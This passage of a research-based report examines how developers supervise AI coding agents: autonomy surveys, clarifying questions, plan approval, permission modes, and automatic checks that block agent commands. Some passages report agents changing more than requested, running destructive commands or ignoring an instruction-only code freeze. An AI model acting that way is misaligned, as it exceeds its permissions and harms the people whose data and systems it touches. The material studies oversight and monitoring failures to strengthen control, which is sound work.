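- **Differences between developers (27.6%).** Some people give agents more freedom in everything.
- **Differences between activities (2.1%).** Some activities get more freedom from nearly everyone.
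- **The rest (70.3%).** This includes measurement error and anything specific to one developer's handling of one activity.

Variance is based on squared distances, so the 13-fold ratio makes the contrast look larger than it is. The typical difference between developers is about 3.6 times the typical difference between activities. The last part of the variance may also include large task effects that differ between developers. If one developer lets the agent work freely on tests but supervises its documentation, and another does the opposite, the task matters to both but the averages stay the same. In the survey behind Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues similarly found that the same programmer may want strict oversight of some files and much lighter oversight of others.

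Familiarity with the work may explain some of this. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers each use agents for 45 minutes on tasks of their own choosing. Nine worked within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and let the agent lead the implementation, closely watching its decisions and the program's output but not necessarily reading the code. The remaining developer, also on an unfamiliar task, implemented it himself and used the agent for explanations.

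The developers checked the code least where they knew least, which fits the decision rule if mistakes there do little harm. Unfamiliar code takes longer to review, and a reviewer who doesn't know it will probably miss more errors, so reviewing it is less worthwhile. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this pattern is.

### Whether the task or the person matters more

The task seems to matter a great deal in the Microsoft survey and hardly at all in Wu's, but much of this difference comes from the statistics they report. The Microsoft survey's odds ratio describes the average gap between two kinds of work, while Wu's share of variance describes how much of the total spread that gap explains.

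In the Microsoft model, task type, the four ratings and the developers' traits together explained 7% of the variation in the level of automation they accepted. Accounting for each developer's general tendency to accept more or less automation raised that to 49%. So in that survey too, unmeasured differences between developers explained far more than the type of task.

On average, both groups were also more cautious about planning than about checking. In Wu's data, the odds of high autonomy for planning were about 0.46 times the odds for testing. In the Microsoft data, the odds for design and planning were about 0.25 times those for quality and risk. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Microsoft model adjusts for who is answering, which tends to push odds ratios further from 1.

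A real difference may remain, and several features of the studies could account for it:

- **Accepted or granted.** The Microsoft developers described what they would tolerate over the next few years. Wu's respondents described what they do now, where habit and convenience may count for more.
- **How refusals appear in the data.** The Microsoft coding includes a refusal to involve AI as L1. Wu and colleagues left out answers of "not applicable", which may include people who keep agents away from an activity entirely. That would hide some of the strongest task preferences.
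- **The sample.** Microsoft developers share an employer and many of its tools and rules. Wu's respondents came from 25 countries and many kinds of workplace, so they had more reasons to differ from one another.
- **Product settings.** Many agents apply one permission setting to a whole session or project. A developer who wants free test runs and strict control of schema changes may have to choose one level for both, which makes reported autonomy look more uniform than the developer's wishes.
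- **Time.** About 13 months separate the two sets of answers. In that period agents became far more common. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used them at work in April 2026, up from 31% in its 2025 survey.

Careless answers in Wu's data may also contribute to the result. People who tick the same number for every activity increase the measured differences between developers and shrink those between activities. Wu and colleagues rejected nearly two-thirds of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly, and checked the rest for repeated answers. The result held separately among the social-media and Prolific respondents, so careless answers are unlikely to explain all of it.

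The categories also group dissimilar tasks. The Microsoft group "quality and risk" combines testing with security and compliance, although testing was near the opposite end of Wu's list from the other two. Documentation is part of meta-work, the most guarded Microsoft category, yet developers there were willing to delegate it further than mentoring. Security work includes both scans that change nothing and decisions to let code through, so a single permission rule for it would be too broad. Permission rules are better based on the type of action and whether it can be reversed.

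If the level of autonomy depends largely on the person, one developer may carefully review a schema change before approving it, while a colleague lets the agent make the same change without approval. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions an agent may take freely, which need approval and who checks the effects.

### When developers step in

In Wu's survey, 57% of respondents watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. They could select several reasons for intervening:

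| Reason for intervening | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The three most common reasons all concern what the developer wanted. Asking the developer to approve each command doesn't address them well, because each command can be harmless while the whole run solves the wrong problem. For example, if the developer wanted only the leap-year fix but the agent decides to replace the billing program's date library, each edit may still look harmless.

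When developers were asked where an agent should check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. An agent should propose a production change before making it, and ask for clarification when its instructions are ambiguous.

The check-ins developers wanted partly matched the problems they had reported. Of those who had intervened because of a misunderstood task, 66% wanted a check-in on ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Of those who had stopped an agent for changing too much, 59% wanted it to pause when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. For excess time or cost, the figures were 63% and 20%. Having stopped a risky command was not clearly linked to wanting any particular check-in. These are associations within one questionnaire, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether the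 check-ins would have prevented the problems.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Most developers set up some form of approval. In Wu's survey, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, and in Stack Overflow's survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% blocked agents from making unapproved system changes. But requiring approval doesn't mean that anyone examines the request.

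Wu and colleagues asked people how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Of all respondents, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). But an internet request can have permanent effects, as the false police tip showed.

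People who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. Chance could easily explain that difference. One possible reason is that code comes as a diff, a display of changed lines that a reviewer can study and return to. To judge an action request, the developer has to predict its effect, often in the middle of other work. Consistent with this, people who inspected diffs were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

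In 48 of 77 comparisons between an activity and a type of action, respondents who granted agents more autonomy also approved more without close review. Higher autonomy was not associated with greater use of other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. Among respondents aware of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

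Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness. Adjusting for frequency and length of use may not fully account for this. Some quick approvals are also reasonable, such as for a familiar command in a disposable copy of the program. The questions left out allowlists, which are settings that approve chosen commands in advance. The results describe what people remember doing and can't show how many bad requests they approved.

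Although 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who found approval requests and interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say this. That pattern fits the concern that people review each request less carefully as requests increase, but the explanation may instead be that people who already struggle to understand the code find interruptions harder.

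### What would make developers grant more

Wu and colleagues also asked respondents what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 answers into groups, and an answer could belong to more than one.

| What the agent would have to be | Share of answers | Example of what people asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 66% | It checks its own work and understands the project |
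| Observable | 35% | It keeps a log that people can review |
| Bounded | 34% | It can reach only what the developer permits |
| Reversible | 19% | Every change can be cleanly undone |

At least one of the last three appeared in 59% of the answers. Developers can often get these properties without a better model, by using sandboxes, logs and checkpoints. Yet only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

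People may want more or less control over a task than it needs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a study of many US occupations, found that workers wanted more human involvement than experts judged technically necessary on 47.5% of tasks. This doesn't show that the workers were wrong, because a task that AI can do alone may still go better with a person involved. Testing that would require assigning comparable tasks to different levels of automation and counting the mistakes. A Microsoft developer's refusal to give up sign-off, or a freelancer's habit of letting the agent run, shows what each will accept, but either could be letting more errors through.

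## Questions and plans before the work starts

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Clarifying questions and plan approval can both catch a misunderstanding before the agent changes any code. With a clarifying question, the agent asks for information missing from the request. With plan approval, the agent reads the code, describes the changes it intends to make, and waits for the developer to accept, correct or reject them. An agent asks a question only if it notices that something is missing, but a plan can also reveal an assumption the agent didn't notice making, as long as the assumption appears in the plan.

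### From a vague bug report to a question

Sphinx is a program that turns text files into web pages and PDFs. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, use a shortened bug report about it. A user complains of unexpected spaces in the PDF output but leaves out what the fault looks like, how to reproduce it and which software versions are involved. An agent could handle the report in four steps:

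1. It finds the gap. Several different faults could put extra spaces in a PDF, and the report doesn't narrow them down.
2. It checks whether the repository can fill the gap. The code shows how Sphinx formats a PDF, and the agent can build a small document to try it, but neither shows what this user saw.
3. It asks the user for the part that only the user has.
4. It adds the answer to the task. If a screenshot shows a space before each piece of code, the agent can write a test that fails until that space is gone.

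It is useful here to ask whether the user can share screenshots of correct and incorrect output, because anyone who has seen the fault can answer quickly. GPT-5's question about whether the intermediate file contained explicit spaces or "TeX glue", the stretchable space that the typesetting program inserts, was much less useful. Few people who report a bug would know, and the agent could probably find out by building a document itself.

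### How much the answers help

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking questions helps when software tasks lack information. They used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which are real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python repositories, and had GPT-4o reduce each one to a vague summary. Six models then tried to resolve the issues in three conditions: with the full text, with only the summary, and with the summary and up to three exchanges with a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user. It was given the full issue and the locations of the files to change, and it had to say when it didn't have an answer. A fix succeeded if it passed the repository's tests.

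Asking questions raised the success rate of all six models, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with full issues, compared with 59% for Deepseek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. These percentages include issues that a model could resolve from the summary alone, so they overstate how much the questions recovered.

The models in that experiment date from 2024 and 2025. Two experiments from 2026 give success rates for all three conditions. In *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 removed selected kinds of information, such as error messages, from SWE-bench Verified issues. One model then wrote the questions and another, Seed OSS 36B, wrote the fix. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build new software for 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000.

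| Experiment | Agent | No questions | With questions | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asking What Matters* | Seed OSS 36B, with questions by GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

In each row, asking questions closed between 50% and 70% of the gap between vague and full requests. The gains are larger on the Upwork tasks partly because a task counted as complete only if the software met all of its requirements, of which there were about five. Without questions, GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements but completed only 6% of the tasks.

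Li and colleagues ran all three conditions only on these two inexpensive models. In the condition with questions, the nine models they tested completed between 39% and 67% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best at 67%, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60%, so stronger models also fail often when the client's first message is incomplete.

### Gaps that agents don't notice

In the main *Ambig-SWE* experiment, the models had to ask questions. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them a random mix of full and vague issues and let them choose whether to ask. The prompts ranged from neutral, allowing questions if anything was unclear, to strong, stressing that success depended on having all the details.

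| Model | Vague issues where it didn't ask, neutral prompt | Same, strong prompt | Full issues where it asked anyway, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Under the strong prompt, both Claude Sonnet models became much better at telling summarized issues from full ones, though Sonnet 3.5 still asked about more than a third of the full issues. Llama asked about nearly every issue, and Qwen never asked. The test was fairly easy because the summaries were vaguer than most badly written issues, which tend to include some code or an error message.

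Later models also often did not ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports on 300 sessions of simulated office work in which every request lacked some information. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That label is hard to justify when every request had a gap, although agents could complete some of the tasks without the missing information.

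An agent told to ask questions can still miss requirements, because it also has to notice when gaps remain. The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment were told to clarify the requirements and could ask as many questions as they liked. They stopped asking when the client had fully explained, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

### Questions that bring little back

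Some questions waste the user's time because the repository already holds the answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Haiku 3.5 asked which file contained a particular piece of code. The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and got nearly as much new information as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. Llama asked fewer but vaguer questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds, and the simulated user often had no information to give.

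What an agent asks about also matters. *Asking What Matters* compared 700 attempts to resolve issues with different pieces of information missing. Success was most closely linked to having error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes. This ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap, but it fits how people debug, since an error message often points to the faulty file. Only 10% of GPT-5's questions were about errors, while 30% were about how to reproduce the fault.

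### Answers that don't reach the code

An agent can also get a good answer and fail to use it. Li and colleagues let their agents finish asking questions, then copied each conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent answered test questions about the requirements, and in the other it wrote the software. When the client had fully explained a requirement, agents still described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases and incompletely in another 2% to 15%.

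Models also wrote incorrect code for requirements that they explained correctly. These made up between 6% and 8% of all requirements for each model. In one task, the program had to report an error for malformed data but accept a valid empty history. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this rule correctly, but its code converted every input to a list before checking it, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid one.

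Qwen 3 Coder sometimes ignored the simulated user's answers and searched the code for files it had already been told to change. It resolved 52% of the issues where the user had named the files and 55% of the others, though it may have asked for file locations more often on harder issues.

Of the three failures, missing or incomplete questioning probably lowers the success rate the most. On the Upwork tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate was 26 percentage points higher when it was given the complete requirements than when it had to ask questions, and misunderstood answers are too rare to explain most of that gap. The model failed 25% of the tasks even with complete requirements, so better questions would not have helped with those.

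### Asking at a better moment

An answer loses value if the agent has already built on a wrong guess. Gulati and colleagues measured this by giving agents the missing information at fixed points in a run, whether or not they had asked. On general tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, an answer 10% of the way through raised the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed from 0.40 to 0.78. An answer at 30% raised it to 0.50, and by 70% an answer no longer helped. Information about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway.

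Late answers may be more useful in coding tasks than in others. When the agent was missing a constraint, such as a rule that the fix must respect, the chance of success was 0.56 with no answer, 0.81 with an early answer and 0.68 with an answer 90% of the way through. This result, from Gulati and colleagues' own data, contradicts their conclusion that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The result rests on few tasks, since only 18 of their 84 task variants involved coding.

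Li and colleagues also tested whether agents should finish asking questions before they write code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the tasks when it had to ask all its questions first and 26% when it could alternate between asking and coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%. Agents that alternated also understood the requirements less well at the end. They may have confused old assumptions with new answers, or put off questions they should have asked at the start. A sensible practice is to settle the goal first but let the agent ask again if it discovers a constraint, and then to update the plan and tests along with the code.

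Prompts are the simplest way to change when agents ask, but they work unevenly, as the table above shows. Another method uses a separate component to find gaps in a request. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) describes an assistant in which a classifier first judges whether a request is clear and a second model writes questions only if it isn't. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, split the work between an agent that looks for missing information and one that writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two agents resolved 69.4% of vague SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. They also asked less on simple tasks than on complex ones.

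*CONTRA* (2026) first searches broadly for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, then discards the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than three other methods did. The comparison covered agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Training can build such judgements into the model itself. The obvious reward would be whether the final code works, but that would require a full coding run for every set of questions the model tries. *Asking What Matters* instead trained a small question-writing model, CLARITI, on a score that a judge model can compute from the questions and the issue:

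score = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the request doesn't already answer. Diversity penalises questions that would fit any issue. Answerability is the share of questions whose answers appear in the full issue. Relevance gives more weight to the kinds of information most closely linked to success. The judge checks the four in this order, and a set of questions that fails one check gets no credit for the later ones.

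The coding agent resolved 36.8% of 250 issues with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of only three issues, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Training CLARITI without the answerability score lowered the agent's success rate to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% it reached with no questions. The paper attributes this drop to unanswerable questions filling the agent's context with useless text. That is probably not the full explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and a smaller GPT-5 model, whose questions were also 34% answerable, raised the success rate to 29.6%.

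These methods still need to distinguish doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the agent's own work. The decision rule uses the same distinction to separate asking from proposing. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) estimates the two kinds of doubt separately for assistants that call software tools. Only the user can resolve the first kind, but an agent that is unsure whether its code works should run a test.

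### Simulated users are more patient than real ones

In all these experiments, software simulates the user. *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges that its simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. The simulated user replies at once, reads every question, has the specification and has no other work to interrupt. A real developer may be in a meeting, answer two questions out of five, or not have decided yet. The success rates also don't account for the developer's time, so they can't show whether a question was worth asking.

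Some simulated users also get help with their answers. Li and colleagues had a second model review the client's replies to 4,418 questions before the agent saw them. It sent back the replies to 561 questions, and 46% of those changed from wrong to right. Without the review, those errors would have misled the agent on about 6% of all questions. Real clients have no such reviewer. Because one misunderstood requirement can make a whole Upwork task fail, a few wrong or missing answers could remove much of the gain.

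In other ways, simulated users are less helpful than real ones. Most can repeat only what the full specification contains, whereas a real user could run a command and send the output, or point out that the question is based on a mistake. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), people removed or obscured three to five critical details from each task, and the simulated human revealed one only if a question targeted it directly, though a colleague would often volunteer more.

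In the real Upwork conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first message emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, which suggests that clients supply a lot early on. Simulations are therefore reasonable evidence that questions help, but weak evidence of how much. They allow fair comparisons between agents that ask a similar number of questions, but they overrate agents that ask many.

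### Plans for approval

Since agents often fail to notice gaps, a developer needs some way to see assumptions that the agent didn't ask about. Suppose the developer wants the leap-year fault in the billing program fixed. The agent reads the code without changing anything and presents this plan:

- Correct the rule in the shared date function.
- Add tests for 29 February in leap years and ordinary years.
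- Repair the customer records that the old rule marked invalid, on the assumption that the company wants to keep them.

If the developer wants those records deleted, they can see the misunderstanding in the last line before the agent changes anything. If the agent had written "update the affected records", the developer might have approved it with deletion in mind. A useful plan therefore lists the files and data the agent will change, the tests it will run and the assumptions it is making. The developer can correct a line, and the corrected plan becomes the agent's instructions. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, applied to the whole approach instead of a single command.

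Requiring approval works only if software blocks edits until the developer approves the plan. Hedwig does this by tracking whether the agent is researching, planning, implementing or reviewing, and allowing only the actions that suit each phase. In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, the agent presented a plan that named two files and edited them only after approval. In the next session, Hedwig didn't repeat its earlier design question, but it still required approval of the new plan because that plan covered more than one file.

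To argue for check-ins before the end of a run, Shukla and colleagues cite the 48-person experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which 81% of participants preferred intermediate checkpoints and tasks took about 14% less time. The participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The time saved depended on when the agent made its mistake:

| Position of the error | Change in total time with intermediate checkpoints |
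|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Checkpoints took extra time, but participants spent 17% less time finding errors and 22% less waiting for the agent to redo its work. Each check was also 38% quicker because it covered fewer steps.

The study design favoured intermediate checkpoints because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and Zhou and colleagues scheduled the checkpoints using error rates they had set themselves. Most participants agreed that the checkpoints reduced errors, but this was their opinion, as the study mainly measured time. The checkpoints also came during the run, when there were results to inspect.

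The study therefore supports plan approval only indirectly. Checking saved the most time on early errors, and a misunderstood goal is the earliest possible error. Zhou and colleagues suggest reviewing a plan before execution for this reason, but they didn't test it. A developer may also find mistakes harder to spot in a plan than in a finished result.

Even a carefully reviewed plan leaves some decisions for later. "Repair the customer records" may be what the developer wants, but the agent can then run the repair command on the wrong database. The developer can't check the command when approving the plan, because the agent hasn't written it yet.

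## Approving actions while the agent works

After a developer approves a plan, three things can still stop a wrong command: a fixed rule, the limits of a sandbox, or a decision about that one command. A product can get that decision from the developer through an approval prompt, or from an automatic check, which is a second model that permits or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person.

### From a proposed command to an executed one

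The language model writes each command as text, and the software around it decides whether to run it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order of decisions in Claude Code when the automatic check is on. With a few exceptions for sensitive files and very destructive deletions, the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The program looks for a matching rule. A deny rule refuses the command, an ask rule brings up an approval prompt, and an allow rule lets the command run.
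2. If no rule matches, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the automatic check.
4. If the check blocks the command, the agent receives a notice and looks for another way.

If the agent proposes a migration on the live database, a deny rule that matches the command stops it at step 1. Without such a rule, the command reaches the automatic check, which blocks production migrations by default.

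A sandbox restricts commands without evaluating them. If it has no connection to the live database, a migration of that database fails even if the developer approved it by mistake.

Fixed rules are dependable because, as Anthropic explains, the program enforces them, not the model. Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was only an instruction to the model. Claude Code's automatic check treats a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block. But the check finds such remarks by rereading the conversation each time, so it can lose one when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

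However, many restrictions are hard to write as rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security instructions that developers write in prose for Claude Code. A classifier estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, and permission patterns don't inspect file contents. An allow rule can also permit more than its author expects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains.

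### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code combines these controls into six permission modes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. A third setting sends those requests either to the user or to Auto-review, a second agent that checks them automatically.

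The table places each setting on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for three steps of the billing run. It assumes that the live database is on another computer and, except in the "don't ask" row, that the developer has written no rules.

| Product | Setting | Edit a project file | Run the tests | Migrate the live database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Code | Accept edits | 7 | 5 | 5 |
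| Claude Code | Plan | 5, for the whole plan | 7, if the check permits it | The check blocks it by default |
| Claude Code | Auto | 7 | 7, if the check permits it | The check blocks it by default |
| Claude Code | Don't ask | 7 if a rule allows it, otherwise refused | Same | Same |
| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Codex | Read-only, ask on request | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Codex | Workspace, ask about untrusted commands | 7 | 5 | 5 |
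| Codex | Workspace, ask on request | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Codex | Workspace, Auto-review | 7 | 7 | 7, if the second agent permits it |
| Codex | Workspace, never ask | 7 | 7 | Fails |
| Codex | Full access, never ask | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The level 7 settings are at that level only if the developer follows the session. In an overnight run that nobody watches, they are at level 8. None of the settings uses level 6, the timed veto.

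The scale describes only what the person does, so it can't distinguish Claude Code's auto mode from its bypass mode. Both are at level 7 for running the tests, even though a second model can stop the command in auto mode and almost nothing can stop it in bypass mode.

The two products also have different defaults. In the December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, new interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode. Codex by default asks the user for approval only when the agent needs to leave its sandbox. Its defaults also take into account whether changes can be undone. Codex recommends letting the agent edit files if the folder is under version control, and read-only mode if it isn't. It also makes Git's own records read-only, so the agent can't easily damage the history a developer would need to undo its work.

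The approval mode can also change how often the agent asks questions. Anthropic notes that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the request depends on them. A developer who turns it on to avoid approving test runs may therefore not be asked whether to repair or delete the invalid records.

### How developers use these settings

Developers were turning off approval prompts before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

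More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but turns may also last longer when nobody has to approve anything, which leaves more time for an interruption.

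Interrupting is better for correcting the agent's direction than for preventing damage. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A developer who sees the agent replacing the wrong library can stop it after three files, but a command that deletes production rows may finish before anyone reacts.

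Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these classifications. Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, and it couldn't tell whether some of the actions were simulated. The sample covers many kinds of agent, and about half of the calls were for software engineering.

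Even this rough figure suggests that a product could ask about every irreversible action without interrupting people often. By comparison, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 720 of which needed permission to leave the sandbox. Asking a person each time would have meant one prompt for about every 14 actions, mostly for ordinary network requests and small scripts.

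By June 2026, many people had found ways around the approval prompts. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Adding an automatic check therefore often introduces review where there was none.

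### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. It gave these figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default for several subscription plans.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would approve that many commands if 97 of every 100 were harmless. People may also reject plans more often for reasons unrelated to attention. A plan contains many decisions that someone might want to change, and rejecting a plan in Claude Code keeps the agent in planning mode so that the developer can request changes. Developers who use plan mode have also often chosen to review the agent's approach. The gap still shows that people use plan approval to redirect the work and rarely use action prompts that way.

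To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session in a test environment, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

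Anthropic's figures allow a fuller comparison:

| | The check blocked the command | The check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| The tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A second reviewer adds little if they don't read the prompts. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If they had reviewed everything the check let through, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

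The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This fits habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the same effect with security warnings. Some of the decline may have another cause, though, because people who click through quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

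Habituation can't be the main problem, because testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session. Reducing the number of prompts would therefore not be enough, and the prompts would also have to make the danger easier to see.

Paid testers in an artificial project may behave differently from developers. They didn't know the code, had nothing of their own to lose and may have wanted to finish quickly. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Having something to lose doesn't guarantee attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, for six of the seven types of action, developers in safety-critical work reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers.

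### A second experiment with different results

No independent team appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers. The closest comparison is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Participants who approved each action individually allowed 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They stopped about 60%, more than four times the share in Anthropic's experiment.

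The set-ups differed in ways that could explain much of this gap. Each person in that group saw seven overreaching actions in a short session, so bad requests were common enough to keep them alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. Real coding sessions are more like Anthropic's test, but the other experiment shows that people can catch many bad actions under better conditions, so the 13.6% figure is not a fixed limit on human attention.

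Another group first wrote four rules saying which consequences they would accept, and the system then asked them about only some actions. Among the first 94 participants, the share of overreach this group blocked was 25 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action (95% interval 10 to 40). The rules may not have covered actions that people hadn't foreseen, though a rule that forbids one known command is still useful.

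### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in actual use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how explicitly the user had asked for an action, and the other measured the severity of the harm:

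| Severity | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Overwriting a scratch file, which is local and fully reversible |
| 7 | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Leaking a company's entire source code |

A harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

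This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester experiment, but Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random. Its guidance recommends manual approval for sensitive work and high-stakes production changes. If developers follow that advice, agents in manual sessions have more opportunities to delete production data, so harm could be more common there even if people reviewed prompts as well as the check did. But people who choose manual approval may also be unusually careful, which would make harm less common in those sessions.

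The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag sessions in which the check blocked a dangerous attempt, those sessions would add to the auto-mode total without containing any harm, and so lower the auto-mode rate. Anthropic doesn't explain the flagging in enough detail to rule this out. The model that graded severity may also have made mistakes, and Anthropic sells the product that did better.

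There is strong evidence that people often click through approval prompts, but weaker evidence on how much harm the automatic check prevents. A fair test would randomly assign developers working on their own projects to manual approval or the automatic check, then have people who don't know which one each developer used grade the harm.

### Legitimate actions blocked and dangerous ones missed

An automatic check's catch rate means little without the number of legitimate actions it blocks, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports both figures for an early two-stage version. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and tends to block. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

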